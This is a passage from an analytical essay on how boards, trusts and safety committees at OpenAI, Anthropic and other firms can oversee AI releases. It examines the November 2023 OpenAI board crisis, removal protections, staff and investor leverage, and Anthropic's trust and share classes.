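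Altman or a delegate still makes the ordinary release decisions, but the committee can overrule them. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested two delays, according to Not For Private Gain. He said that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model in many other cases, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

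This is better evidence than most oversight bodies can offer, but OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Managers may have agreed with the requests, or the delays may have mattered little to them. In either case, we still would not know what happens when Altman badly wants a release and the committee refuses.

The delays OpenAI has announced since then don't settle this either. In August 2026 it said it had paused some training for two weeks, the first such pause over safety, according to Forlini. It held back its largest training runs for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes these pauses and the delay of a model called Astra as company decisions, and does not mention the committee. The committee may have approved them or pressed for them privately. Management may have acted first because it expected the committee to object, in which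 case the committee had some influence without issuing an order.

Managers can weaken a committee by narrowing its remit. Kolter told the Associated Press that the remit of OpenAI's committee covers far more than threats to human existence (Fortune (2025)), but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines "safety and security". The committee's explicit power to halt applies to releases, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The agreement also lets the committee review how OpenAI develops models, so it may have the authority to stop a dangerous test, but only the contract could confirm that.

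OpenAI also writes the standards its models must meet. It promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year but had last changed it in April 2025, and the framework contained no specific safeguards for a model with "critical" hacking abilities. When Astra reached that level, OpenAI had to work out the safeguards as it went along. In May 2026 it published a separate, narrower framework, and it can face penalties under California law for breaking that one. A committee that can halt a release regardless of the framework's thresholds is less exposed to this problem, but it would still have to explain why a model that passed management's tests was unsafe.

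Meta must follow its Oversight Board's decisions on whether a particular post stays up, but not the board's advice on policy. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), who are members of the board, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, but this figure gives a minor change the same weight as a major one. The board had no power to stop Meta when it decided in January 2025 to end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

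An AI company could copy this arrangement and still control every decision that matters. For example, an outside panel might issue binding rulings on whether a chatbot should have refused a particular request, while management alone decided whether to train a more dangerous model. The number of rulings would then be a poor measure of the panel's power over catastrophic risks.

Axon's ethics board could discuss bigger questions but had no power. The company set it up in 2018 to advise on AI and other police technology, and in 2019 followed its advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In spring 2022, most of the board advised against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced the plan for school drones that led nine members to resign.

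Smith paused the project within days. The resignations drew attention that the members' private advice had not, but they also left Axon without most of the people who had objected. A company that pauses a plan instead of cancelling it after its critics resign can restart it later with fewer critics to consult. Giving the members a right to be consulted before any public announcement would have been a small change and might have avoided the episode.

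### Who can dismiss them

OpenAI's committee members have little protection against removal by the Foundation's other directors. California's agreement doesn't limit the reasons for removing them, and it names Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring. The chair must always be someone who isn't on the company's board, but Christiano would now also qualify. The Foundation must notify California before making material changes to the committee's authority, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says Delaware will receive notice of significant governance changes. Replacing one member with a more agreeable one might not require notice to either state.

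Meta's Oversight Board has better protection. Members can serve up to three three-year terms, and the trustees can remove them for breaking a code of conduct but not for their decisions. Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to adopt similar rules, with fixed, staggered terms and removal only for cause.

Caputo proposed extending similar protection to the staff who supply the information. He modelled his proposal on independent US agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president could remove only for reasons such as neglect of duty. OpenAI's board would have to ratify appointments to the Safety Advisory Group and the Preparedness team, whose members would be protected from removal. A separate fund would pay for their work, so that a dispute with the chief executive wouldn't threaten their livelihoods.

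In government, this protection has since largely ended. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not shield the Federal Trade Commission's members from dismissal by the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone who uses it. Members of dozens of other agencies have probably lost their protection too. On the same day, the court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition".

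The ruling doesn't stop a company from adopting for-cause removal, because it concerns the president's constitutional powers, while a private company's charter and contracts fall mainly under state law. But the majority's concern about accountability partly applies to companies, since a chief executive who can't remove a safety official can blame that official when something goes wrong. Caputo answers that a president is supposed to serve the public, whereas an AI company's interest in profit can conflict with the public good. Protected officials are therefore easier to justify in a company than in government, although he concedes that they would slow decisions and use up resources.

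The litigation also shows that a removal rule may offer little protection when a decision is urgent. President Trump dismissed the officials, who then had to sue. Lower courts ordered two of them back to work, but the Supreme Court suspended those orders while the cases continued. A safety official who won a similar case after a year would return long after the company had released the model. For the rule to work, a company would have to keep a dismissed official in post, or at least pause the disputed release, until someone independent had ruled on the dismissal.

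The wording of removal protections matters as well, because many agency statutes allow removal for "inefficiency", which an impatient chief executive could easily allege against a slow safety review. The two sides in the October dismissals at OpenAI might also have disagreed about whether there was cause. Requiring the safety committee's consent before managers could fire senior safety staff would take that judgement away from the people under review. It would also make it harder to dismiss a safety researcher who does poor work, so the requirement should probably cover only a few senior posts with fixed terms.

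The Federal Reserve is a more useful model than a rule that only protects overseers from dismissal. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and it pays for itself from interest on the government securities it holds. It also employs hundreds of economists, so its governors don't have to rely on the White House for their view of the economy. OpenAI's committee has no visible equivalent of that staff, and protecting its members from dismissal would not give it one.

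Another option is a quorum rule, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the tools that Congress still has. An agency with too few members to act can't punish the companies it supervises, so vacancies can help those companies. An AI company could instead require a vote of at least three safety committee members before any major release. Managers would then gain nothing by forcing members out, because an empty committee would block the release. The rule would also let members block major releases by resigning, even for a bad reason, and it would fail if allies of management chose the replacements.

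## How staff and investors can defeat a board by leaving

The OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman in November 2023 gave way within five days, although nobody outside the board could dismiss it. Rules against dismissal would therefore not have helped it. OpenAI was a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors and controlled the commercial company beneath it. Microsoft held 49% of that company but had no say in who sat on the board, and OpenAI had told investors in writing to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

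### Five days in November

The board had six members that autumn. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were outside directors. Three other directors had left earlier in the year, and the board had deadlocked over adding an AI safety expert, so four votes were enough to fire the chief executive. Fried and Reiter reconstruct most of what followed.

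Around noon on Friday, November 17, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned in protest, and three senior researchers also quit.

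Over the weekend, Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's own executives pressed the board to take Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director, whom Sutskever later identified in testimony as Toner, answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. The board also explored a merger with Anthropic, without success. Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", according to Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

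On Sunday, November 19, Altman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The board instead replaced Murati, who wanted to rehire him, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. It told staff that firing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team, and it promised jobs to everyone else at OpenAI.

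By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The count later reached 745. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the firing three days earlier.

The board yielded by Wednesday, November 22. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. As concessions to the old directors, Altman and Brockman stayed off the board for the time being, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation ended.

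The threat to leave also affected who would supervise Altman next. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, jurors saw texts in which Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed possible new directors, Courthouse News reported. According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about making his return conditional on the old board leaving and Nadella approving the new one. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had proposed him for the board before the crisis.

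### The dispute over motive

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found that the firing came from a breakdown of trust rather than a concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI never released a written report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached this view.

Testimony since then supports much of the first conclusion. Toner told the court that a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, rather than any single act, led to the firing (Robertson and Lopatto, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, 2026). Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

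But several of the disputes about honesty concerned safety. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, goes through evidence that the court unsealed before the trial. In her deposition, McCauley agreed that six matters had contributed to the decision:

- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had told directors that a safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, which McCauley counted as a misrepresentation.
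- He had not disclosed that OpenAI tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's review.
- He had not told directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He had falsely claimed that McCauley wanted Toner off the board.
- He had said, wrongly in her view, that OpenAI's lawyers considered a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary.

Four of the six are about safety review or safety expertise. Sutskever also connected Altman's conduct with safety, testifying that it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence (The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)).

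These accounts can be reconciled. The directors depended on Altman to tell them which models had passed review, and they had stopped believing him. They don't seem to have fired him because they thought a particular model was dangerous, but a board that depends on reports it doesn't believe can't oversee safety, even if every product so far has been harmless.

It is a separate question whether the directors were right about Altman. He denies trying to deceive them. Sutskever had written them a 52-page memo, but he took most of its screenshots from Murati. He admitted in his deposition that he never asked Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo claim, although Kwon was central to it. He didn't know whether the model had gone through review. The jury in Musk's lawsuit sided with Altman (KTVU's *Live updates*), but the suit was about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the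 board had good grounds to fire him.

### What control is worth when staff can go

If the staff who signed the letter had resigned, OpenAI's board would have kept the company's trained models, brand and contracts, much as someone who controls a steelworks keeps the furnaces when the workers leave. But rivals would have overtaken those models within months, and the roughly 25 people who had not signed by the final count were far too few to run ChatGPT, let alone build its successor.

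A board that cares only about its mission can accept the loss of the company's value, and Toner's reported answer to Kwon follows that logic. But accepting the loss counters a threat to leave only if the dangerous work stops when the company fails. In November 2023 the staff could have moved to Microsoft, where the work would probably have continued with no nonprofit board above it.

Suppose the directors believe there is a 10% chance of a serious accident under the current chief executive. Under a new one, the chance would be 6% if the staff stay and 12% if they leave for a company with weaker oversight. If the probability that they leave is *q*, firing the chief executive gives an average risk of 6% + (6% × *q*), which is below 10% only if *q* is less than two-thirds. On Friday the directors might reasonably have thought *q* was that low, but by Monday afternoon they could hardly have thought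 so, and giving in had become the safer choice by their own standards.

If the staff had been unable to continue the work elsewhere, and the risk after a mass departure had been only 4%, the board should have held firm whatever the value of *q*. Microsoft's job offer therefore removed the board's best argument for letting OpenAI collapse.

At least one signatory reasoned similarly. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety (as reported on Sarkari Forms). Sutskever said in his deposition that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed".

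California law makes such threats easier to carry out. The state's courts generally won't enforce non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer can resign and start at a rival the next day. If OpenAI's staff had been bound by an enforceable one-year ban, they would have faced a year without similar work, and the board could have waited to see who really left.

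Trade secret law still applies in California, so departing employees can't take a company's code or models with them. That would normally slow a team trying to rebuild its work elsewhere. But according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, Microsoft's 2023 agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to nearly all of OpenAI's technology, except artificial general intelligence. Microsoft also had the computers needed to continue the work. Few other employers could have made it so easy for OpenAI's staff to move.

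Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Signing the letter was easy because the threat was conditional, and once most colleagues had signed, refusing was probably more uncomfortable. People like Campbell signed to *avoid* a move to Microsoft. Some of the threat may have been a bluff, but the board couldn't find out without risking the company.

### Staff who own shares

Employees would normally lose from a risky strategy, since a company in trouble cuts jobs. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that AI companies are different because a young company can't afford to pay scarce researchers enough in cash, so it gives them shares. The chapter uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers whom the company can't do without and who also have a large stake in its future profits. Unlike ordinary shareholders, who can only sell or sue when they are unhappy,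 superstakeholders can stop the work, so amoral drift can happen without a takeover.

Owning shares can give an employee a strong reason to want a risky launch. Suppose the launch has a 60% chance of doubling the value of the company's shares and a 40% chance of wiping them out. If it fails, the employee will lose their job and expects to spend $100,000 worth of time finding another. An employee with only a salary loses $40,000 on average from the launch. If they also own $3 million of shares, they gain an average of $600,000 on the shares, or $560,000 overall.

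This incentive was unusually pressing for OpenAI's staff. When the board fired Altman, Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Staff had had few earlier chances to sell. According to the chapter, outside investors were backing away from such purchases during the crisis and considering marking their OpenAI shares down to zero. After Altman returned, the sale went ahead and closed in February 2024.

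OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote to Altman and Nadella that it would cost Microsoft about $25 billion to pay employees for their OpenAI equity, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. The lower figure is an average of about $32 million for each of 770 employees, though early staff presumably held far more than recent hires. If Microsoft had paid them, employees could have left without losing the money that might have kept them at OpenAI.

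The evidence doesn't show that money was the main motive. Sutskever had about $4 billion in shares and testified that he wasn't worried about losing them. Others may have been loyal to Altman or angry at a board that wouldn't explain itself, and Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. A better test would compare staff who had a lot to sell with staff who had little, but more than nine in ten signed, which leaves little variation to explain.

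The chapter describes its account of the crisis as partly speculative. It suggests that insulation may have contributed to the board's defeat, because directors who answered to no shareholders and were far from the daily work may not have realised how staff and Microsoft would react. An ordinary board with investors' representatives on it would probably have learned of their likely reaction within an hour.

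### Money and computing power

Investors can threaten a board even if none of the staff want to leave. Many pay in stages, so a company that has announced a $10 billion investment may have received only a small part of it. If the company has $1 billion in the bank and spends $400 million a month, it can last about eleven weeks without another payment. A board that wants to hold back a product for six months would then need the investor to keep paying, even if the charter gives the board the final decision.

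According to Musk's lawyers, Microsoft staged its funding to make OpenAI more commercial. Their filing says that Microsoft's board approved an initial $2 billion but put in only $1 billion, hoping the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". Later, Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to get the next $10 billion. By the time OpenAI's board fired Altman, the company had received only a fraction of that $10 billion, according to a report that the *Amoral Drift* chapter cites.

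An investor that withholds money also damages its own investment, so its threat to do so is normally less believable. Microsoft's shares fell by almost 3% after the firing, and its AI products relied on OpenAI's models. Hiring OpenAI's team would have reduced the damage to Microsoft, because it would have kept the people and its rights to the technology even if its stake became worthless.

Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power. Altman had told an interviewer earlier in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. In public, Microsoft promised to keep supporting OpenAI under Murati. It didn't need to threaten to withdraw that support, because the directors already knew that OpenAI depended on its servers. A supplier can also apply pressure less visibly, for example by taking longer to provide new capacity.

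Lawsuits were a weaker threat. Several investors considered legal action, and Kwon accused the directors of breaching their duties, but the crisis ended before anyone tested a claim in court. The investors had accepted terms that put the mission ahead of profit, and in Delaware typically only the directors themselves or the state attorney general can sue to enforce a nonprofit board's duties. A lawsuit could still have taken up the directors' time and money and caused them stress.

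Investors can also use new funding to change a company's rules. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made part of its later funding conditional on OpenAI removing the limit on investors' profits. OpenAI removed the limit in 2025. Its investors never voted on the change, but the company needed their money. State officials prevented a larger change that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

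### Google's ethics council

Staff can also bring down an oversight body because they object to it on ethical grounds. On March 26, 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met.

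The petitioners were only about 2% of Google's workforce, compared with more than 90% at OpenAI, and they asked Google to remove one member, James, rather than close the council. Google's managers could have replaced her or defended her appointment. Closing the council was easier because it had no significant powers and no product or payment depended on it.

The same employees who might support a safety body against an impatient chief executive could also refuse to accept its members. Google could easily have asked staff about the candidates before announcing them, but that might have produced a council that employees liked and the rest of the public distrusted.

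### What might keep people from leaving

OpenAI's directors had prepared a case against Altman, including a memo from Sutskever, but they shared little of it. They gave the public a short statement about candour, and Altman testified that even he received little justification, in what he called an "incredible betrayal" (Quartz (2026)). The directors had reasons to be secretive, since Sutskever believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them, and publishing the screenshots would have exposed Murati as a source.

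A better-prepared board would have checked the main claims first-hand, had a fuller statement ready for Friday afternoon, and made sure that its interim chief executive supported the decision. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, but within two days she was trying to bring Altman back. Sutskever later said that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. OpenAI's board didn't publish its evidence, so we can't tell how many employees it would have persuaded. Publishing it might have won over those who felt insulted by the silence, but it wouldn't have changed employees' financial interest in the share sale.

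A reserve fund could address part of the money problem. It could not have matched Microsoft's offer, since $25 billion was nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI in total, but a smaller fund could have given the board more time. Paying each of 770 employees $500,000 to stay for three months would have cost $385 million. A promise to complete the share sale on the agreed terms might have reassured them more. No leading AI developer appears to have set up a reserve for this purpose. Meta's trust funds its Oversight Board, not the company's operations during a dispute.

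Companies could also change what staff earn from a release. The *Amoral Drift* chapter considers giving employees shares after three years, with more if the company meets safety goals and fewer if there are accidents. Many listed companies already tie executives' pay to social or environmental targets, but research cited in the chapter finds that executives nearly always meet them, which suggests that the targets are easy. Three years is also too short for harms that take a decade to appear, and researchers won't accept a ten-year wait when a rival pays sooner.

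Another idea in the chapter is to raise money through debt that penalises a change of mission. One type of bond needs no repayment if the company meets its social goals. Another converts into shares, diluting everyone else's stake, if the founders abandon the mission. The company could use the cash to pay staff more in salary and less in shares. Lenders willing to accept a low return would be hard to find in an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars at a time.

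OpenAI tried to limit financial rewards by capping profits for investors and employees, but the cap was too high to have much effect. Microsoft's return on its first $1 billion could reach 20 times the investment, and its chief financial officer wrote internally that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". OpenAI has also moved towards more frequent share sales to keep current and former employees happy. Regular sales leave less of an employee's wealth at risk from a single boardroom decision, but people who have already sold their shares can also afford to leave over smaller disagreements.

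Using several computing suppliers is the countermeasure that companies have tried most, mainly for commercial reasons. Anthropic uses both Amazon and Google, and OpenAI now buys from others besides Microsoft. When a company has two suppliers, neither can stop its work alone, but both may want the same fast release, particularly if they own shares in the company, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. A more radical answer is to use less computing power. At the trial, Campbell agreed that commercial products need huge amounts of it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (Piedmont Exedra). A developer that took this view would depend less on suppliers, but would probably also have less influence over how others build AI.

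Staff are the hardest allies for a board to secure. OpenAI's board had two of the most senior people in the company on its side, and it lost both within three days. Employees who privately agree that a chief executive is untrustworthy may still leave if nearly everyone else plans to go. A board would need to know beforehand which teams would stay, and whether those teams could keep existing products running. Giving staff a formal say in choosing directors might help, though they could use it to elect permissive directors as well as cautious ones. Anthropic's employees have some votes through their shares.

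Potential allies may also leave before a board needs them. OpenAI later closed both of its long-term safety teams, and Campbell said that about half of her team left rather than take other jobs there. Until 2024, departing employees risked losing their vested shares under OpenAI's exit terms unless they promised not to criticise the company. Someone who left over safety and wanted to speak about it might have lost a lot of money, while Microsoft had been discussing how to compensate those who followed Altman.

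A board can reduce the risk that staff will leave by asking less of them. Few people are likely to resign over a six-week delay that leaves their boss, their shares and their project in place, and halting a launch takes fewer workers than carrying it out. Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had obtained delays without resistance is consistent with this. But if a chief executive ignores an order to delay, the board can only fire them, and it then faces the same threat that OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

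## Anthropic's trust and special share classes

Anthropic protects its safety decisions mainly by splitting up the votes that shareholders would normally hold. A trust of outsiders elects most of the directors, the founders control nearly all other shareholder decisions, and staff can settle a dispute over one board seat. Investors bought about $81 billion of stock in the November 2026 public offering and got almost no say in the company.

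### A shareholder with no money at stake

In 2021 Anthropic wrote an outside committee into its investment documents, and in 2023 it turned the committee into the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In its announcement of the trust, Anthropic argued that AI could greatly help or harm people who have no contract with the company. The general public can't bargain over terms the way customers and suppliers can, and directors who answer only to shareholders have little reason to bargain on its behalf.

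The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they would lose no money if a safety delay took 5% off the company's value. By contrast, the Foundation that controls OpenAI also owns about a quarter of it.

Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and not to run the company or set ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they would make sure that executives had good reason to check new models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the listing documents expressly deny the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

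*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of the shares changed hands. This was probably meant to give the trust's directors time to object. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a power to block important decisions. But the 2023 announcement mentions only notice, so the trust would probably have to block decisions through the board.

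The trust is a Delaware purpose trust, which serves a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, quotes the trust's lawyers as saying that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Both seem more likely to sue a trustee for being too cautious than for being too lax.

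### Choosing the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Four of them ran the RAND Corporation, a research group, or charities. The fifth was Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit (Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*).

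Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which are short for a body that is supposed to resist pressure. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three years, and governors of the Federal Reserve serve fourteen. The other trustees can remove a troublesome colleague without proving misconduct, by declining to renew the term. Three trustees who agreed could replace the other two within a year. The same rule lets the trust remove a bad appointee quickly, and because investors and employees don't vote on the trustees, outsiders can influence them only by persuasion.

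Turnover has been high. By the time of the listing, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained from the original five. The other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October, so half of the four trustees had served for less than six months.

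None of the four trustees is mainly an AI safety researcher, although the listing documents name AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on the structure, which makes the trustees' backgrounds matter more.

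A decent answer to this criticism is that the trustees' main job is to choose directors, which takes judgement about people more than an ability to rerun a safety test. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the financial crisis of 2008, so he has experience of making unpopular decisions from a protected office. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. But a trustee who can't tell a good safety report from a bad one will also struggle to tell whether the directors are reading these reports properly.

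According to *The Filing* (thesythesis.ai), the trust can ask for an external review of Anthropic's risk reports. If so, the review would help by giving the trust a source of information that doesn't depend on managers, which OpenAI's safety committee seems to lack. How useful it is depends on who picks the reviewers and what Anthropic lets them see.

Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law scholar, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview with Stokel-Walker. He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The founders' direct influence has presumably faded, since four of the original five trustees have left. But every later trustee was chosen by people whom Anthropic's board had chosen, or by trustees whom those people selected.

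### A majority that lasted about a month

In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would be able to elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust gained that right in February 2026, when it could fill four of the seven seats. It filled the fourth on April 14 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It had already elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors; and Jay Kreps, a software executive.

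Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the trust had still not replaced him in late October. That left six directors, three of them elected by the trust. The other three were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the board's chair; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the charter that loops examined in early October, the chief executive broke ties. If the trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei would have cast a second, deciding vote.

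For more than five months, the trust was entitled to elect a majority of the board but didn't have one. The trustees could have filled the empty seat whenever they agreed on someone, though finding a qualified director with no conflict of interest may have been slow. It isn't clear whether the tie-break rule survived the charter changes that came with the listing. Still, an oversight body that wants to be ready for a dispute can't leave its deciding seat empty that long. A rule giving a trust-elected director the casting vote during a vacancy would have avoided this problem.

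### Votes by share class

The listing left Anthropic with five classes of stock. Only one was on sale to the public.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects four of seven directors; no general vote | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, including those for the other three directors | None |
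| E | Staff other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | The remaining 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google, other partners and Anthropic's charitable fund | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

Founders of technology companies often keep extra votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Combining founder control with a separate trust is much rarer.

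The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however much stock Anthropic issues. If there are 12 billion Class A votes, for example, it carries about 12.05 billion. The founders need this fixed majority because they own little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%.

While the Class F share exists, nobody can take over Anthropic without the founders. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general vote and couldn't elect any directors. Anthropic therefore doesn't need a poison pill to stop someone from buying control, and a proxy fight can't succeed unless the founders support it or can't agree among themselves.

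The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so four of the seven are enough. If they can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, such as 60 to 40, so ordinary shareholders in effect decide the matter. Only founders who remain in the group count towards the majority. If four left, two of the remaining three could direct more than half of the votes in a company worth $1.5 trillion.

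Founder control would protect a safety delay only if the founders wanted one. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave each with about $4 billion. A 5% fall in the share price would then cost each founder about $200 million. The pledge makes their financial incentive to avoid such a fall much weaker, but trustees have no such incentive.

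Class N stock keeps Anthropic's big suppliers out of shareholder votes. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner's account of the final prospectus. But voting was never their main source of influence. Anthropic runs its models on their computers, and its supplier contracts also set conditions for drawing on some of its financing.

The listing weakened this financial pressure. Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion subject to conditions, and the chipmaker AMD was to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips. At the listing, Google paid $10 billion and AMD $2.5 billion outright, which reduced their remaining commitments by the same amounts. Anthropic estimates it will net about $117 billion from the listing and the private share sale alongside it. About $71 billion of its commitments, mostly for computing, fall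 due in the twelve months after September 2026. A cautious board could probably go a year without asking a supplier for money, which OpenAI's board could not have done in 2023.

### The seat that staff can decide

The trust does not fully control all four of its seats. One is a "designated" seat, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. When the trust nominates someone for this seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision. If the committee refuses, Anthropic's staff decide by vote.

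The trust's four seats out of seven are the smallest possible majority. If its three ordinary directors want to stop a release and the three directors whom the founders elect want to go ahead, the designated director has the deciding vote. If that director backs the release, the trust can try to replace them, but the committee can object and put the question to the staff. Staff may own valuable shares and may have spent a year building the model. At OpenAI in 2023, more than nine in ten employees sided with the chief executive.

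Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, presumably by this route. The founders have no Class E shares, so they can't vote in the staff ballot, but they run the company and have a lot of influence over those who can.

They are also represented on the committee that can call the vote. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and KSL reports that Anthropic counts as one because of the independent trust's power over the board. The company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on the committee, where she can help vet the trust's choices.

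A self-appointing trust could also go wrong, by falling under one person's influence or by halting harmless models year after year. The staff vote gives people who understand the technology a check on the trust. Their power is limited, because the committee can't pick its own candidate or affect the three ordinary seats. Staff might even side with the trust, since many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI risk. A ballot would at least show the trustees early whether they had support inside the company.

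Most of this benefit would remain if directors elected by the trust held the committee's veto, or at least if no executives sat on the committee when it used the veto. The trust and the founders currently each have firm control of three seats.

### What an 85% override would require

Anthropic's lawyers thought the trust might turn out badly, so they included what they called a failsafe, by which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the lawyers' own article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the required majority would grow over time because the company would have less need to change the design as it learned from experience, and commitment would matter more as its technology became more powerful.

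The threshold had reportedly reached 85%, and it seems to have stayed the same after the listing. 凤凰网 reports that once founder control ends, the trust will continue until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it chooses to dissolve with the board's approval. The report doesn't explain how the founders' special votes would count before then. A second-hand summary is weak evidence for a rule whose exact wording matters this much, so the possibilities are worth working through.

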